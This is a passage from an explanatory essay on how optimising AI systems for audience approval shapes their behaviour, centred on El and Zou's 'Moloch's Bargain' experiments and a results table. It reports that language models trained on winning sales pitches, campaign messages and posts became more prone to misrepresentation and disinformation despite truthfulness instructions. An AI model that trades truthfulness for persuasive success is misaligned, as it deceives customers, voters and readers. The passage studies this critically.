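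High average fitness also wouldn't be enough if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, because rare failures could make the expected result disastrous even if nearly all programs were close to the best reachable level. Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances, combine their code or adapt to what people do. Agents in a market could do all of these things, so the model is more useful for identifying a danger in how people reward AI systems than for predicting how a population of them would develop.

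### Models tuned to win customers

Developers can already select for whatever pleases an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning messages. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

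Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Share of messages before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 0.5 points | misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
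| | Llama | 5.9 points | misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Qwen | 3.0 points | disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.9 points | disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 7.5 points | disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 points | disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more readers while containing less disinformation, so competing for an audience doesn't always favour falsehood.

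Some of the increases look larger as percentages than as counts. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, or about 31 more false posts per 1,000. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. The abstract pairs that 14% rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain in sales, the larger of the two, increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40% with one method and 57% with the other, although Qwen gained almost no sales from either. The results show that training for popularity often made messages less truthful, but they are weaker evidence that the lies won customers.

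Real people shared the simulated customers' preference for the trained Llama's product descriptions. In a separate test, people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the rate among simulated customers. This makes the experiment more relevant to real advertising, though the people chose between descriptions and did not buy anything.

The audiences in the main experiment saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against the product. Like Ely and Szentes's buyers, they couldn't select against a defect they didn't see. Real customers can return a camera that doesn't match its description and leave a bad review, and a seller that loses enough money this way has a reason to train its agent differently. Voters and readers have fewer remedies. A false report may never do its reader any noticeable harm, and El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm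 from disinformation, while the organisation that deployed the model may face consequences only if a court finds it liable.
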